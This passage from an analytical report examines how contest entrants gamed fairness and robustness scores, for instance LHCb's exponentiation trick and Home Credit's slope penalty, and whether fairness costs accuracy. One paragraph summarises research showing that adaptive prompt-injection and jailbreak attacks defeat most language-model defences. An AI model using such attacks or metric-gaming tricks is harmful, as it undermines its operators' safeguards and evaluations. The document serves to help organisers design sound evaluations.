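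Nothing in the paper suggests that pimed-lab tried to exploit this. The team trained two neural networks on the area around the tumour and combined them. As in the NIJ contest, the outcome was fairly rare, and a cautious model that can't distinguish patients well will seldom give anyone a probability above 0.5. The scoring formula rewards it for flagging hardly anyone. FME, by contrast, deliberately chose its models based on a combination of performance and fairness.

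### Most of the gap was noise

The random-guessing baseline had an average gap of 0.218. Random guessing treats every group alike, so all of that gap came from chance in small groups. The test set had about 45 patients under 40, and if they responded at the average rate, only about 13 of them were responders. In that group, the true positive rate has a standard error of about 0.14 for an entry that flags half of the patients at random, and about 0.03 for one that flags 1%. A team could therefore improve its fairness score just by flagging fewer patients, even if its model had no real bias.

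Garrucho and colleagues give a 95% interval for each average gap, but in eight of the table's 15 rows the gap falls outside its interval. FME's gap, for example, is 0.212, and its interval runs from 0.223 to 0.556. The intervals come from the bootstrap, which tends to exaggerate gaps between small groups, so they don't reliably show which entries were fairer.

### Why the same formula worked for tumour outlines

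The segmentation results were much more sensible. Performance was the average of two measures, one of how much the predicted tumour overlapped with the tumour an expert had marked, and one based on the largest distance between their boundaries. The fairness score was 1 minus the average gap in these measures. The baseline this time was a well-established segmentation model instead of random guessing. Garrucho and colleagues state that 12 teams beat it on both performance and fairness, but their results table shows 11. Of the top 12, only HWT@YCH fell short, scoring 0.934 on fairness against the baseline's 0.937.

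MIC won with scores of 0.819 for performance and 0.953 for fairness. The same four teams would have led the ranking if fairness had not counted. The main change near the top was AIH-MAMA's rise from seventh place on performance to fifth overall. The team had trained its model to reduce differences between groups.

Fairness had the same stated weight in both tasks, but teams' scores varied more on performance in segmentation and more on fairness in treatment prediction. In segmentation, the standard deviation across teams was 0.109 for performance and 0.019 for fairness. In treatment prediction, it was 0.022 for performance and 0.094 for fairness. As a result, the effective weight of fairness, meaning its actual influence on the combined scores, was about 13% in segmentation and 101% in treatment prediction. Performance had an effective weight of about −1% in treatment prediction because teams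 with better predictions tended to have slightly lower combined scores.

A few very weak entries account for much of the variation in segmentation performance, but performance also varied more than fairness among the 12 teams above the baseline. Their performance scores span a range of 0.09, and their fairness scores 0.03. The formula worked because some models were much better than others at finding tumours. In treatment prediction, nearly every model performed close to chance, so the noisy fairness scores determined the ranking.

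### What the Pareto fronts show

The published results are enough to work out the Pareto front for each task. The last column gives the fairness weights at which each entry has the highest combined score.

| Task | Entry on the front | Performance | Fairness | Wins if the weight on fairness is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | MIC | 0.819 | 0.953 | below 73% |
| Segmentation | FME | 0.807 | 0.957 | 73–90% |
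| Segmentation | CALADAN | 0.764 | 0.962 | above 90% |
| Treatment prediction | PM | 0.558 | 0.613 | below 9% |
| Treatment prediction | FME | 0.541 | 0.788 | 9–31% |
| Treatment prediction | AI Strollers | 0.526 | 0.799 | never |
| Treatment prediction | pimed-lab | 0.496 | 0.885 | above 31% |

In segmentation, MIC wins under any weighting that most organisers would consider. The other two entries are on the front because of fairness advantages of less than 0.01, well within the margin of error. In treatment prediction, the winner changes at a weight of 9% and again at 31%. Reducing the weight on fairness from 50% to 40% changes the places of six of the 15 entries, counting the baseline, and reducing it to 20% changes the places of 13.

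The winner, pimed-lab, stays on the Pareto front despite making nearly constant predictions and performing below chance, because no other team had such small gaps. However, a fully constant prediction would dominate pimed-lab, since it has a higher balanced accuracy (0.500 against 0.496) and no gap.

Rather than only banning constant predictions, an organiser can guard against useless models by adding a constant prediction to the results as a reference and excluding every entry that it dominates. In MAMA-MIA, this would have removed pimed-lab and four other teams and left PM, FME and AI Strollers on the front. The organiser does not have to decide how much weight to give fairness.

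### Gates and adaptive weights

Garrucho and colleagues recognise that equal weights can favour models that are fair but clinically uninformative, and that a team can narrow a gap between groups by lowering performance for the better-served group. For future contests, they propose giving credit for fairness only to models that perform above a baseline, and adjusting the weight on fairness according to how well the model performs or how difficult the task is.

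A minimum accuracy requirement would have excluded pimed-lab, but the winner would have depended on where the organisers set it. If entries had to beat the random baseline's balanced accuracy of 0.504, nine teams would have passed and FME would have won. If they had to be significantly better than chance, only PM would have passed, so fairness would not have affected the result.

The lower gate is also easy to pass by luck. An entry that flags half of the patients at random has a standard error of about 0.025 on its balanced accuracy, so it would exceed 0.504 more than 40% of the time. A nearly constant entry could also pass. If it flagged five patients and was right about three, its balanced accuracy would be 0.508, and its small gaps would probably put it ahead of FME. A gate would work better if it required something a hospital needs, such as finding at least half of the patients who will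 respond. The organisers would also have to set it far enough above chance that a random entry is unlikely to pass.

Adaptive weights avoid a sharp cutoff, but if each entry's weights depend on its own accuracy, a team can sometimes score higher by submitting a less accurate model. Suppose the weight on fairness rises steadily from zero at a balanced accuracy of 0.5 to one half at 1. The constant prediction would then score only 0.5, and PM would win with 0.561. But a model with a balanced accuracy of 0.90 and a fairness score of 0.20 would score 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.62. If its balanced accuracy improved to 0.95 and its fairness stayed the same, the weight on fairness would rise to 0.45 and the combined score would fall to 0.61.

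Setting one weight for the whole task avoids this. The organisers could give fairness a small weight when the best baseline is no better than chance and a larger one when models are already useful, as in segmentation. They would have to choose the weight before seeing the final entries, for example after a validation round.

Another option is to multiply the scores, provided that chance performance counts as zero. If balanced accuracy is rescaled so that 0.5 becomes 0 and 1 stays 1, PM gets 0.116 × 0.613 = 0.071 and FME gets 0.081 × 0.788 = 0.064. A constant prediction gets zero, and pimed-lab gets less than zero. PM's balanced accuracy is only 0.018 higher than FME's, which is less than the standard error, so even with this formula we could not have said with any confidence which model was better.

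When no entry is clearly better than guessing, the organiser can also withhold the prize. NIJ's rules let its director do this if no entry deserved an award. MAMA-MIA's organisers could reasonably have published the results of the treatment task, where the highest AUC was 0.572, without naming a winner.

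## How have entrants exploited scores for stability and robustness?

Teams won NIJ's fairness prizes by flagging nobody, exploiting a threshold they knew beforehand. Robustness scores have a similar weakness. An organiser can test a model under only a few conditions, so an entrant who knows the tests can build a model that passes them without being robust. In a 2015 physics contest, the top teams reached a perfect score with models that made no physical sense.

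### Two gates in a search for a forbidden decay

LHCb, an experiment at the Large Hadron Collider, ran the Flavours of Physics competition on Kaggle for three months. Its physicists were looking for a tau particle that decays into three muons. The standard theory of particle physics forbids this decay, so finding it would be a breakthrough. Rousseau and Ustyuzhanin (2020), in *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets*, report that 673 teams submitted more than 10,000 solutions. Ustyuzhanin was one of the organisers.

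Nobody had ever observed the decay, so the organisers had to simulate it. In the test data, every event with the decay was simulated, while the background events came from real collisions. A model could therefore score well by spotting flaws in the simulation, without learning anything about taus.

The first gate was meant to prevent this. It used a control channel, a well-known decay that looks similar and for which the organisers had both real and simulated events. A model that ignores the flaws should give both kinds similar outputs. The organisers measured the difference with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic:

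KS = max |F_simulated − F_real|

Here F is the share of events with an output at or below a given value. If 40% of the simulated control events and 50% of the real ones got an output of 0.3 or less, KS would be at least 0.10, above the limit of 0.09, and the entry would fail.

The second gate tested whether a model's outputs depended on the particle's mass. Physicists recognise a decay like this by a peak in the number of events at the tau's mass. A model that selects events near that mass more often would create such a peak from background events alone. The organisers divided the events into mass ranges, compared the distribution of outputs in each range with the overall distribution and averaged the squared differences. This Cramér-von Mises (CvM) value had to stay below 0.002, which corresponds to a typical difference of about 4.5 percentage points.

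Entries that passed both gates were ranked by a weighted AUC, which counted some parts of the curve more than others. The top teams scored 1.0, so their models separated simulated decays from background perfectly in the parts of the curve that carried weight. Rousseau and Ustyuzhanin explain that these teams had bypassed the checks and mention a "trick of exponentiation".

A simplified example shows how exponentiation could do this. Suppose a team has a weak model with output w that doesn't exploit the flaws in the simulation, and a second model with output s that does. The team submits w/2 + s¹⁰⁰. If s is 0.9, s¹⁰⁰ is only 0.00003, but if s is 0.999, it is 0.90. As long as the events used for the gates rarely get an s close to 1, their outputs depend almost entirely on w, and the entry passes. Simulated tau decays with an s of 0.999 or more go to the top of the ranking, so the team is rewarded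 for the second model even though the gates barely tested it.

The organisers had also given every team the data for both checks and the program that computed the CvM value. Honest teams needed these to find out whether their models would pass. But the data and program also let a team test tricks locally as often as it liked, without using up a submission.

### The jury's prize

LHCb had foreseen that the complicated rules might tempt teams to look for workarounds. The leaderboard decided the main prizes, worth $15,000, but a jury of physicists awarded a separate prize for the model most useful to them. The organisers examined the top 20 participants' solutions and found several that avoided the unphysical shortcuts. Vicens Gaitan and Alexander Rakhlin received the physics prizes.

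Gaitan added a small number of simulated control events to the training data and labelled them as background, a method he called data doping. A model that takes signs of simulation as evidence of a tau decay misclassifies these events, so it learns during training to ignore those signs.

Rakhlin first trained 20 neural networks to find the decay as well as they could. He then added a second stage that adjusted their output until it passed both gates, which lowered performance only in the third decimal place. This method aims directly at the organisers' thresholds, as a cheating entry would. It is more acceptable because the user can limit how far the second stage departs from the original model. A physicist can distinguish it from cheating by reading the method, but an automated check of the final predictions could hardly do so.

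The jury could reward sound work, but it didn't take prize money away from entries that had got around the gates. An organiser who wants to deny such entries the money needs a rule requiring leaderboard winners to pass the review too.

### Defences that worked until the attackers saw them

Tests against deliberate attacks have been just as misleading when the attack programs didn't suit the defence.

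A 2017 NeurIPS contest had separate tracks for attacks and defences, which the organisers ran against each other. A defence earned points for every altered image it still classified correctly. The winning defence, from a team at Tsinghua University, put a network in front of the classifier to clean up the images. The attackers had to write their programs without seeing this defence. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, later applied a standard attack to the cleaning network and the classifier as a single model, which reduced the accuracy to 0%.

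The contest tested defences only against attackers who hadn't seen them. Some real attackers are in that position, but the results couldn't show how well the defences would hold up once attackers had seen them.

Many published defences had a related problem. Most attack programs use the gradient, which shows how to change an image slightly so that the model's error rises fastest. A defence that makes the gradient useless, for example by rounding the inputs, stops these programs even if harmful changes still exist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven relied on this effect. Using attacks designed for each defence, known as adaptive attacks, they broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

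Researchers then began to test their own defences with adaptive attacks, but not always well. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke another 13 defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, although the developers had generally tried adaptive attacks themselves. Developers may be less effective at breaking their own defences because they want them to work.

RobustBench, a leaderboard launched in 2020, made the evaluation harder to exploit. It runs a standard set of four attacks, one of which doesn't need gradients. It excludes some kinds of defence, such as those that behave randomly, because the standard attacks can't measure them reliably. If somebody finds an adaptive attack that lowers a model's accuracy further, the leaderboard can take the lower figure into account. An entry's score can therefore fall long after submission, which suits a research leaderboard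 better than a contest that must award a prize on a fixed date.

The same mistake recurred with language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against prompts that try to make a model break its rules or follow an attacker's instructions. In the originally reported tests, almost no attacks succeeded against most of these defences, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. A contest on adversarial robustness should therefore let attackers study the finalists' defences before naming a winner.

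### A penalty that worse predictions could remove

In the 2024 Home Credit contest, entrants could exploit the scoring formula itself, so they didn't need to get around a separate check. Home Credit, a consumer lender, wanted a model that predicts which borrowers will default and keeps working as conditions change. The contest had 3,858 participants, according to benettia's *Kaggle Home Credit Risk Competition*.

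The scoring program calculated a Gini coefficient for each week of applications. Gini is 2 × AUC − 1, so guessing gets 0 and a perfect ordering gets 1. The program then fitted a straight line through the weekly values and computed:

score = mean Gini + 88 × min(0, slope) − 0.5 × standard deviation of the residuals

The second term penalises a model that gets worse over time but doesn't reward one that improves. The residuals are the distances of the weekly values from the line, so the third term penalises erratic performance.

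Suppose a model's Gini falls evenly from 0.60 to 0.50 over 50 weeks. Its mean is 0.55 and its slope is −0.10/49, or about −0.002 per week. Multiplying the slope by 88 gives a penalty of 0.18, so the score is 0.37. If the entrant spoils the predictions for the earlier weeks, for example by shuffling some of them, so that the Gini is 0.50 throughout, the slope is zero. The score rises to 0.50, even though the lender would be worse off in every week except the last.

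The entrant can also bring the slope to zero less precisely, by lowering the Gini by 0.068 in each of the first 25 weeks. The mean is then 0.516, and the uneven pattern lowers the score by a little under 0.01, to about 0.51. The entrant only needs to know which half of the period an application comes from.

The trick is so effective because the slope term has a weight of 88. With 50 weeks of data, lowering the first week's Gini by 0.01 reduces the mean by 0.0002 but raises the slope term by about 0.002, ten times as much. The weight would have to be below 8.5 for this to stop improving the overall score.

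Weights & Biases' *Creating a predictive models to assess the risk of mortgage clients*, written by a participant during the contest, says that other entrants were "hacking" the metric by adjusting their scores on the test samples to cancel its second term. *Kaggle Home Credit 暂停评测 & 评分讨论*, a Chinese blog post by Coggle数据科学 from 28 February 2024, reports that scoring had been suspended and reproduces the discussion of what should replace the formula.

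### The search for another formula

The host invited suggestions for a new formula, which had to be fairly easy to interpret, resemble the old one, not depend on the contest's own data and have no more than three settings for the host to tune. The table applies the original and some of the alternatives to the falling model and its spoiled version. It leaves out constants and an outer transformation in seifachour12's formula that don't affect the order here.

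| Formula | Falls from 0.60 to 0.50 | Spoiled to stay at 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| at7459: also measures the slope within shorter blocks | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| seifachour12: mean − 1.97 × standard deviation | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| kononenko: mean − 0.90 × standard deviation | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Mean Gini only | 0.55 | 0.50 |

Under the second formula, entrants don't benefit from the cruder trick of spoiling a model only in the first half, because the model still declines within most of the blocks. The formula doesn't prevent gradual spoiling from working.

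Subtracting 0.90 standard deviations greatly reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. As with the average minus standard deviation across groups of people, lowering an unusually good value can still raise the score, in this case when a week is more than 1.11 standard deviations above the mean. In the example, an entrant who capped the best weeks at the ideal level would gain only about 0.0005, compared with 0.13 or more under the original formula. The smaller gain might still matter on a crowded leaderboard.

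Another suggestion, from davutpolat, was to measure how far each week falls below the best week so far. Coggle数据科学 reproduce code that adds this shortfall to the mean, when it should presumably subtract it. The falling model would therefore score about 0.556, higher than the 0.55 that a perfectly steady model with the same mean would get.

jacobyjaeger proposed a score that, unlike the original, can never improve when a week gets worse. It takes averages over four weeks, and the weakest average dominates the score. But the formula takes logarithms and raises them to the power of 69, which a lender would struggle to explain to its staff, let alone entrants.

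The host also decided to change the test data to better represent how a lender scores its customers. A deployed model has access only to past performance and predictions, but an entrant with the whole test set can see which applications come early and which come late. The host expected the change to take two weeks, extended the contest and warned that it probably couldn't rescore old submissions.

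The contest seems to have kept the formula. *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (Tan, 2026) still gives a weight of 88 on the slope in the official metric and reports scores for late submissions to the contest. If the formula did stay the same, the remedy depended on how well the new data hid the dates. An entrant who could work out an application's approximate date from other columns could have continued to spoil the predictions for early applications. Neither 2024 account identifies a leading entry that used the trick.

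The slope term had a second problem, which affected honest entrants too. Tan tested additional features on a sample of 300,000 applications, using the last 27 weeks as the test period. The features raised the stability score by an apparently large 0.22 to 0.30, but the confidence intervals included zero in all four runs. They raised AUC by only 0.013 to 0.037, but that improvement was clearly above zero in three of the four runs.

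The noise comes from the small number of defaults each week. Medina and Kong, in *Home Credit*, give a default rate of about 3.14%. If the applications in Tan's sample were spread evenly over time, each week would have about 100 defaults, and its Gini would have a standard error of about 0.06. Over 27 weeks, the slope term would have a standard error of about 0.13. Part of this error cancels out when two models score the same applicants, but even with a full-size test set, organizers would still have to check how many leaderboard places were due to luck. A penalty this noisy also gives entrants a reason to manipulate the slope even if their models are perfectly stable, because a stable model will show a falling trend by chance about half the time.

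### TrackML ran the entrants' software itself

TrackML, another particle physics contest, combined accuracy and speed in its score and had no known cheating. Entrants had to reconstruct the paths of particles after a collision. A single collision leaves about 100,000 measured points from about 10,000 paths, and the upgraded Large Hadron Collider will produce 10 to 100 billion collisions a year to reconstruct. Existing software took about ten seconds per collision.

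The first phase, in 2018, scored entries only on accuracy. Its 656 participants on Kaggle uploaded lists of which points belonged together. The runner-up's method was accurate but, at about a day per collision, too slow to use in practice.

In the second phase, which ran on the Codalab platform until March 2019, the score combined accuracy with speed. An entry got zero unless it assigned more than 50% of the points correctly, weighted by importance, and took less than 600 seconds per collision. The accuracy threshold was meant to exclude programs that were very fast but very inaccurate. It was demanding, since the starter software from the first phase reached only 22%, and an entrant couldn't pass it by luck. In MAMA-MIA, the threshold was just above chance, so a nearly random entry could have passed.

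The organisers ran every program on their own machines, with two processors and 4 gigabytes of memory. Rousseau and Ustyuzhanin describe several precautions:

- They switched off log files, because a program could have written information about the hidden test data into its log for use in a later submission.
- After the deadline, they timed the programs again on new data and averaged ten runs, since a single measurement could be off by 2%.
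- They banned hacking in the rules and required winners to hand over their software.

The organisers had neither the time nor the expertise to block every sophisticated attack, and during the contest they couldn't read the compiled code that some entrants uploaded. Afterwards, they found no sign of hacking.

But only seven participants scored above zero, so it is hard to credit the safeguards with preventing exploits that so few people were in a position to try. Some of the precautions also made it harder to take part. Without log files, entrants had trouble finding errors in their programs, and few of the Kaggle competitors were used to writing the fast C++ code that the second phase needed. Codalab was also less popular than Kaggle and didn't offer the points that Kaggle users collect across contests.

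The few entrants were very good. The top three all exceeded 90% accuracy in half a second or less per collision, and the first two had come third and fourth in the accuracy phase. For an organiser who wants usable software, a few such entries may be more useful than hundreds that exploit the scoring formula. The low turnout would have been disappointing if the contest had been meant to compare many approaches.

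### Looking for flaws before the contest opens

An organiser could have found the Home Credit flaw in an afternoon by taking one reasonable model, worsening its predictions for one week at a time and then for several weeks together, and recomputing the score each time. If any worsened version scores higher than the original, entrants will probably find it too. The same test works with groups of people instead of weeks, and it would have exposed the flaw in NIJ's formula once somebody tried lowering all the forecasts above 0.5. It is a more demanding test than the welding contest's artificial entries because it starts from a model that people might submit.

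This test would not have caught the exponentiation trick, since those entries didn't need to make anything worse. The trick worked because the gates and the ranking used different kinds of events, which a model could tell apart. Keeping the check data secret would have slowed teams down, but they could still have learned from whether their submissions passed. A better gate would test models on the events that decide the ranking. LHCb couldn't do that for the comparison of real and simulated data, because it had no real examples of the decay it was looking for. In such a case, an expert in the field has to read the winning methods.

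That takes time, so juries tend to look only at the top-ranked entries. LHCb's organisers examined 20 participants out of 673 teams. In TrackML's accuracy phase, the only entry that was good at finding rare particles that start far from the centre of the detector came 100th, and the organisers discovered it more or less by accident.

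## Do fairness, robustness and interpretability cost accuracy?

This question can have two meanings. One is whether the more accurate entries in a contest tend to be less fair, robust or interpretable than the rest. The other is whether even the best possible model would have to lose accuracy to improve on another criterion. The answers can differ, as six made-up entries show.

| Entry | Accuracy | Fairness |
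|---|---|---|
| U | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| V | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| W | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| X | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Y | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Z | 0.92 | 0.86 |

Accuracy and fairness have a correlation of 0.95 across the models, but among the three most accurate models, fairness falls as accuracy rises. Moving from X to Z gains 0.04 of accuracy and loses 0.08 of fairness. U, V and W are weaker models, whose developers could still improve both accuracy and fairness at once.

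Even the downward-sloping stretch doesn't prove that the trade-off is unavoidable. X, Y and Z are the best that six teams produced, and a seventh team might beat all three on both criteria.

### Face recognition: accurate entries were also fairer

The results of a 2020 contest run by ChaLearn, which organises machine learning challenges, look much like this chart. *FairFace Challenge at ECCV 2020* (Sixta, Jacques Junior and colleagues, 2020) reports that 151 people registered and 36 teams took part in the test phase. Entries had to judge whether two photographs showed the same person. The organisers ranked them on AUC, on bias in pairs showing the same person and on bias in pairs showing different people, then averaged the three ranks.

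To measure bias, the organisers divided people into four groups by gender and skin colour. For each combination of other attributes, such as age, glasses and head pose, they calculated how far each group's AUC fell short of the best group's. They averaged each group's shortfalls, and the bias was the difference between the largest and smallest averages. An entry also had to beat a baseline model's AUC, because a model that gave every pair the same output would have had a bias of zero.

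| Place | Entry | AUC | Bias, same person | Bias, different people | Place on AUC alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | paranoidai | 0.999966 | 0.000059 | 0.000012 | 1 |
| 2 | ustc-nelslip | 0.999569 | 0.000175 | 0.000172 | 5 |
| 3 | CdtQin | 0.999827 | 0.000036 | 0.000405 | 2 |
| 4 | debias | 0.999825 | 0.000036 | 0.000460 | 3 |
| 5 | zhaixingzi | 0.999698 | 0.000116 | 0.000237 | 4 |
| 28 | Baseline | 0.859175 | 0.059694 | 0.058601 | 35 |

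Ranking on AUC alone would have produced the same winner and the same top ten, although the runner-up would have dropped to fifth. Across the 36 rows of the full table, including the baseline, the rank correlation between high AUC and low bias is 0.97 for pairs showing the same person and 0.94 for pairs showing different people.

Part of that pattern reversed among the nine entries behind the winner. The more accurate ones tended to have more bias on pairs of different people, with a rank correlation of −0.53 between high AUC and low bias. With nine entries and such tiny differences, this could be chance. Either way, the winner, paranoidai, had higher AUC and less bias than all nine, so none of them had reached a point where reducing bias required giving up accuracy.

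Some of the strong correlation is arithmetic, because a model that makes hardly any mistakes has little room for differences between groups. The runner-up's error, 1 minus its AUC, was about 330 times smaller than the baseline's, and its bias values were about 340 times smaller, so it was about as uneven as the baseline in proportion to its errors. The smaller absolute gap still benefits the people whose faces the model compares.

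The best entries were still biased. The top ten teams' models tended to rate two different dark-skinned women as more alike than two different people from other groups. For pairs of different people, dark-skinned women fared worst in 45.5% of the attribute combinations, compared with 12.6% for light-skinned men.

The winning team's method suggests why fairness and accuracy can improve together. The team trained an extra model on the pairs that its main model got wrong, and used the extra model's output only when that model was extremely confident. According to the team, this did a lot to reduce bias. If a model's remaining mistakes are concentrated in one group, correcting them improves both fairness and accuracy.

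### Toxic comments: a fairness score made of accuracy scores

In 2019, Kaggle hosted a contest for Jigsaw, a unit of Google's parent company Alphabet that builds software for rating how toxic online comments are. *Conversation—AI*, a set of slides by Vasserman, a member of Jigsaw's staff, reports that a naively trained model gave the sentence "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" a toxicity score of 0.82. More than 3,000 teams competed to build models that would avoid such errors.

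The score was the average of four parts. One was the ordinary AUC over all comments. The others used AUC on selected comments, with a separate calculation for each identity, such as Muslim:

- **Within the group:** toxic and harmless comments that both mention the identity.
- **False alarms:** harmless comments that mention the identity, against toxic comments that don't.
- **Missed abuse:** toxic comments that mention the identity, against harmless comments that don't.

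For each of these three parts, the scoring program combined nine identities using a power mean with p = −5. The settings appear in the grading code of MLE-bench, an OpenAI benchmark that reuses Kaggle contests to test AI agents. Suppose a model has an AUC of 0.95 for eight identities and 0.80 for the ninth. The power mean is 0.924, compared with an ordinary average of 0.933. A small improvement for the ninth identity raises the power mean 2.8 times as much as the same improvement for any other.

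A model that gave every comment the same score would get 0.5 on all four parts, so it couldn't win by performing equally badly for everyone. But every part measures how well the model separates toxic comments from harmless ones, so a better model will usually improve on all four.

Later experiments on the contest's data support this. In *Investigating Bias In Automatic Toxic Comment Detection* (2021), the five models with the highest AUC ranked in the same order on the bias metric, except that the first two swapped places. Keeping the models' word representations fixed during training lowered AUC by 0.36% on average and the bias metric by 0.48%. The paper suggests that the two measures may correlate because the bias metric includes AUC. *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (Duchêne, Jamet and colleagues, 2023) compared a wider set of models and found that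 a version of the language model RoBERTa was best on both AUC and bias. All the models still tended to associate some identities with toxicity.

Neither paper re-ranked the contest's entries by AUC alone, so it is unclear whether that would have produced a different winner. A small trade-off could have changed many places, because the scores were close. Rounded to two decimals, 208th place scored 0.94 and 1,034th place scored 0.93, according to clist.by's *Standings Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification* (2019). Vasserman reports that the winners used BERT, a language model, and weighted training comments according to the identities they mentioned.

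### Music recommendations: a winner with a hit rate of 1.6%

EvalRS, a 2022 contest on recommending songs, is the clearest case of entrants giving up accuracy for fairness. The organisers removed one song from each user's listening history, and a model had to include that song in a list of 100 recommendations. The hit rate is the share of users for whom the model succeeded, and the miss rate is the share for whom it failed. Tagliabue, Attanasio and colleagues (2022) set out nine tests in *EvalRS*: two of accuracy, five of differences between groups, and two of other qualities, such as whether a wrong recommendation was at least similar to the missing song. The organisers grouped results by users' gender, country and listening activity, and by the popularity of songs and artists. For each grouping, they averaged the absolute differences between the groups' miss rates and the overall miss rate.

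Fifty teams took part. In the first phase, the score was a plain average of the nine tests. For the second phase, which decided the prizes, the organisers rescaled each test before taking a weighted average:

rescaled result = (entry − baseline) / (best phase 1 entry − baseline)

This made small gains in fairness count for a lot in the score. In *E Pluribus Unum*, the organisers' post-mortem, Chia, Attanasio and colleagues (2023) calculate that the denominator for hit rate was about 44 times as large as the one for the gap between users with different levels of activity. If the two tests had equal weights, narrowing that gap by 0.001 would make up for a loss of 0.044 in hit rate, which is more than the baseline model's hit rate of 0.036. Chia and colleagues conclude that this one fairness test was effectively 14 times as important as hit rate, far more than they had intended.

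The scoring formula influenced what entrants aimed for. In *Item-based Variational Auto-encoder for Fair Music Recommendation*, Park, Kim and Kim (2022) describe the winning entry and say they aimed mainly at the group and similarity tests rather than accuracy. The table compares the winning entry with two of their phase 1 models and the organisers' baseline. The percentages show each gap as a share of the hit rate.

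| Model | Hit rate | Gap by song popularity | Gap by user activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1, item-based | 0.2121 | 0.0529 (25%) | 0.0287 (14%) |
| Phase 1, user-based | 0.1593 | 0.0937 (59%) | 0.0323 (20%) |
| Organisers' baseline | 0.0363 | 0.0111 (31%) | 0.0224 (62%) |
| Winning entry | 0.0161 | 0.0023 (14%) | 0.0029 (18%) |

The winning entry found the missing song for about one user in 62, while the same team's item-based model from phase 1 had found it for one in five. That winning hit rate was below the median for submissions, 0.0175. The organisers had set a minimum hit rate, but Chia and colleagues found that many entries scored just above it, which they describe as unintentional gaming.

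Much of the winner's fairness came from its low hit rate. If a model misses 98% of the songs in every group, the groups' miss rates can't be far apart. Relative to the hit rate, the winner was fairer than the item-based model across songs of different popularity but less fair across users with different levels of activity. Park and colleagues themselves criticise the measure for ignoring the hit rate, and propose dividing the average deviation by it. A deviation of 0.01 is 5% of a hit rate of 0.2 but 50% of a hit rate of 0.02, yet the contest treated both as equally fair.

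The drop from 0.21 to 0.016 also doesn't isolate the effect of fairness on accuracy. Park and colleagues forced the list to contain fixed numbers of songs from each popularity group, but they also reduced the model's internal description of each song from 500 numbers to 17 and trained it for fewer rounds. They didn't report how accurate a larger model would have been under the same quotas.

The post-mortem gives a better estimate. Chia and colleagues fitted a straight line through the entries that no other entry dominated on hit rate and the user-activity gap. Along that line, a gap that was 0.001 narrower went with a hit rate about 0.008 lower. Between the two reference points behind the contest's scale, however, hit rate and fairness had improved together. The organisers had in effect used a comparison in which both measures improved to decide how much a narrower gap should count against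 a lower hit rate.

### Search results: room for fairness that rankers don't use

The Fair Ranking track of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of contests for search systems, multiplied relevance by fairness. In 2022, systems searched English Wikipedia for articles that would suit particular groups of volunteer editors. Fairness measured which groups of articles, for example those about different continents, appeared near the top of the results, where readers look most:

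score = relevance × (1 − distance between actual and target exposure)

The target combined each group's share of the relevant articles with figures for the world's population.

*Does Reasoning Make Search More Fair?* (Samuel, Van Durme and Yang, 2026) tested six newer models on the same data. Each model re-sorted the top 500 results from an ordinary search engine, and three of them generated a chain of reasoning before judging an article. Relevance ranged from 0.247 to 1.000 across the experiments, but fairness stayed between 0.33 and 0.35, with or without reasoning.

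Multiplying relevance by fairness barely changes the ranking when models have similar fairness scores. In the experiment that merged two search engines' results, RankZephyr averaged 0.765 for relevance and 0.336 for fairness, while Rank1 averaged 0.763 for relevance and 0.343 for fairness. Multiplying these averages puts Rank1 first, at 0.262 to RankZephyr's 0.257. The other four models keep their places from the relevance ranking.

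More relevant results were therefore neither less fair nor fairer, and a fairness of 0.34 out of 1 is poor. Samuel and colleagues confirmed with a statistical test that fairness before and after re-sorting was equivalent to within 0.05. That margin is more than twice the range they observed, so the test could have missed differences as large as any between these models.

In their most useful experiment, the models received a list that already had nearly all the relevant articles at the top. Most queries had more than ten relevant articles, so a model could have filled the first ten places with equally relevant articles from more parts of the world. None did, but the instructions didn't mention fairness. In this situation, fairness could improve without reducing accuracy.

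The way a ranking model works can also make the tradeoff between usefulness and fairness worse than the task requires. Most ranking models give each document a score and sort by it. In *Scoring Is Not Enough*, Singh, Kash and Ohannessian (2026) prove that this method can't always reach the best combinations of usefulness and fairness, even if the model has the exact relevance of every document.

For example, suppose four documents are equally relevant, one from group a and three identical ones from group b. The four positions get attention of 1, 0.5, 0.39 and 0.33, and unfairness is the difference between the groups' average attention. A model that scores documents one at a time gives the three from group b the same score, so the one from group a ends up either first or last.

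| Position of the document from group a | Unfairness |
|---|---|
| First | 0.59 |
| Second | 0.07 |
| Third | 0.22 |
| Last | 0.30 |

Second place is by far the fairest, and choosing it doesn't reduce accuracy because all four documents are equally relevant. Adding random noise to the scores doesn't remove the problem in general. Singh and colleagues found that a program that re-sorts the whole list afterwards gets much closer to the best attainable trade-offs. The program considers several promising orders as it fills each position.

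### How much a fairness requirement costs

In these contests, entrants could often make their models fairer without losing accuracy, as long as the models could still be improved or several choices were equally good. Once a developer has used up those opportunities, making a model fairer lowers its accuracy, by an amount that depends mostly on how strict the fairness requirement is.

Small adjustments tend to reduce accuracy only slightly because they affect borderline cases. Suppose an organiser can help 100 people and picks those with the highest estimated need. The people just inside the cut-off have a 50% chance of needing help, and those just outside it have a 48% chance. Replacing ten people from one group with ten from another lowers the expected number of correct choices by only 0.2. Closing a wide gap would mean going much further down the list, and each replacement would lower that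 number by more than the last.

In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness–accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (2021), Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani studied decisions about who should get limited help in education, mental health, criminal justice and housing safety. They adjusted the cut-off for each group after training the models, which made the results much fairer with a negligible loss of accuracy.

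That doesn't contradict Tomar's census experiments, in which equalising the odds reduced accuracy far more. Tomar's method had to match false positive rates as well as true positive rates, and it applied to everyone in the data, not only the people selected for help.

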